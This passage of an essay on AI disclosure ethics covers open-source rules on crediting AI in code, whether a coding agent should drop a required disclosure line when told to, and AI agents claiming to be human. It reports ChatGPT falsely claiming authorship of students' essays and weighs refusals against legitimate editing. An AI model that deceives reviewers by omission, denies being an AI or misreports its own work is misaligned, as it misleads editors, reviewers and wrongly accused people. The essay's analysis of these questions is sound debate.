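The meaning of a missing line depends on the project that receives the code. Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of Linux, voted in April 2024 to forbid contributions made with AI tools, and QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a similar ban in 2025. The Linux kernel project instead asks contributors to name the tool in a line that begins "Assisted-by". Only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

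If a project bans AI, a line crediting an agent gets the contribution rejected, so a developer who has used one anyway must remove the line or give up on the contribution. Submitting code to such a project implies that the code follows the rules, so leaving out the line comes close to falsely denying that AI was used. The kernel's rule gives developers less reason to hide AI use, provided reviewers judge credited patches fairly. If reviewers leave those patches until last, developers have much the same reason to hide it as a scientist who fears that a note about ChatGPT will annoy the referees. In a project with no rule on AI, leaving out the line probably misleads few people.

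A coding agent is better placed than a chatbot to tell these cases apart. Software projects usually keep their contributor rules in a file beside the code, which the agent can read before it starts. It could then tell the developer if the project bans AI work, or add a disclosure line if the project requires one. The novelist's publishing contract isn't visible to the chatbot polishing her chapters unless she shares it with the chatbot.

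If the developer still tells the agent to omit a required line, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents both leave some doubt about whether it should comply. Under OpenAI's 2025 edition, leaving out the line counts as a lie by omission because the missing fact would matter to the reviewers, but an explicit instruction could override that rule. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude would weigh the harm. Reviewers rely on the line to decide how closely to check unfamiliar code, and a mistake in an operating system can affect millions of computers. But the developer can delete the line herself in a few seconds.

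### What a writing tool owes to readers

One view is that an AI system owes readers nothing. The person who publishes the work decides what to reveal and answers for it, as she would if she had hired a ghostwriter. She may already have told her publisher about the AI, or her readers may not care. A system that refused to write in her voice, or demanded to know her plans, would insult all the honest users to hinder a few dishonest ones. It would also be hardest on people who depend on this help, such as a scientist working in her third language.

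This view is convincing for the first two requests but much less so for the last. A word processor owes readers nothing partly because it can't answer their questions. When an AI agent corresponds with an editor, the editor relies on what it tells her. The novelist has a right to keep quiet about her methods, but that doesn't include a right to have the agent deceive the editor about who is writing to her. Similarly, a ghostwriter may be willing to keep a client's secret but not to lie about it.

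The opposing view starts from scale. Until recently, an author who wanted someone else to write her book had to find, pay and trust another person, who could refuse or later talk. A chatbot costs almost nothing and won't later reveal the arrangement. A ghostwriter's ethical choices also affect only her own clients, while a provider's decision about how its model responds affects every conversation at once. In a passage of the constitution that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic makes the related argument that honesty matters for Claude partly because its position and influence in society differ from a human's.

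Another part of the argument is that when AI systems deny being AI, people have less reason to believe any agent that says it is human. Suppose half the agents that answer an editor's emails are human and half are AI, and every human truthfully claims to be one. If no AI ever denies being an AI, the editor can trust the answer. If AI agents claim to be human in 30 per cent of cases, an agent that says it is human has a 23 per cent chance of being an AI. If they always claim to be human, the chance is 50 per cent, the same as before she asked. This also harms human assistants, because she can no longer rely on their truthful answers.

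That reasoning applies to the system's own statements. A letter that the novelist signs doesn't make the chatbot less credible, because the publisher reads it as hers. If the publisher finds out she lied, it will trust authors less. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should refuse to write the letter therefore has to rely on the first part of the argument, that help on this scale makes deceit too easy.

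People also overestimate how well a chatbot can identify text it wrote. In 2023 a lecturer at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It replied that it had, and some students had to prove their innocence. Without a record of earlier conversations, a model's answer to this question is a guess, even if its developers want it to be honest. The provider's watermark detector gives far better evidence, and a well-trained chatbot would recommend it instead of answering.

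### What refusal can achieve

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can try another chatbot, write the text herself or give up. Her choice depends on how much work the request would save her. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 people who ask for a one-line denial of AI use. Perhaps 700 write the line themselves, 250 use another chatbot and 50 give up. If it refuses 1,000 people who want a generated novel rewritten until no detector flags it, perhaps only 50 rewrite it by hand, while 700 use another tool and 250 give up.

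If every provider refused, nearly all the people who wanted a one-line denial of AI use would still write one, because typing a sentence is easy. Of the 1,000 who wanted a text disguised, which is a long job, as many as 950 might give up. Refusal could therefore have the most effect on disguising text, but that request is also the hardest for a chatbot to distinguish from ordinary editing. If only one in five people who want their prose to sound less like AI means to deceive anyone, refusing those 1,000 also means refusing 4,000 others. A request for a one-line denial is much more plainly deceitful, at least when the chatbot wrote the text itself, but refusing it accomplishes very little.

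Getting all AI providers to refuse these requests is as hard as getting them all to watermark, and some open-weight models would still comply. The last request is the exception in Europe, because the AI Act applies to every provider that serves the market there.

Telling users about a disclosure rule may do more good than refusing to help. Many people who don't disclose AI use seem not to know that they should, so a chatbot that mentions a journal's policy while it polishes the paper could change what they do. It could also offer to draft the disclosure, so the author wouldn't have to work out what to write.

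A user who has made up her mind will ignore the system's reminder, but it may still matter later. For example, a novelist who claims generated pictures as her own when she registers her copyright can say she misunderstood the law. That will be much harder to believe if her opponent obtains a chat log showing that the system explained the rule to her the day before.
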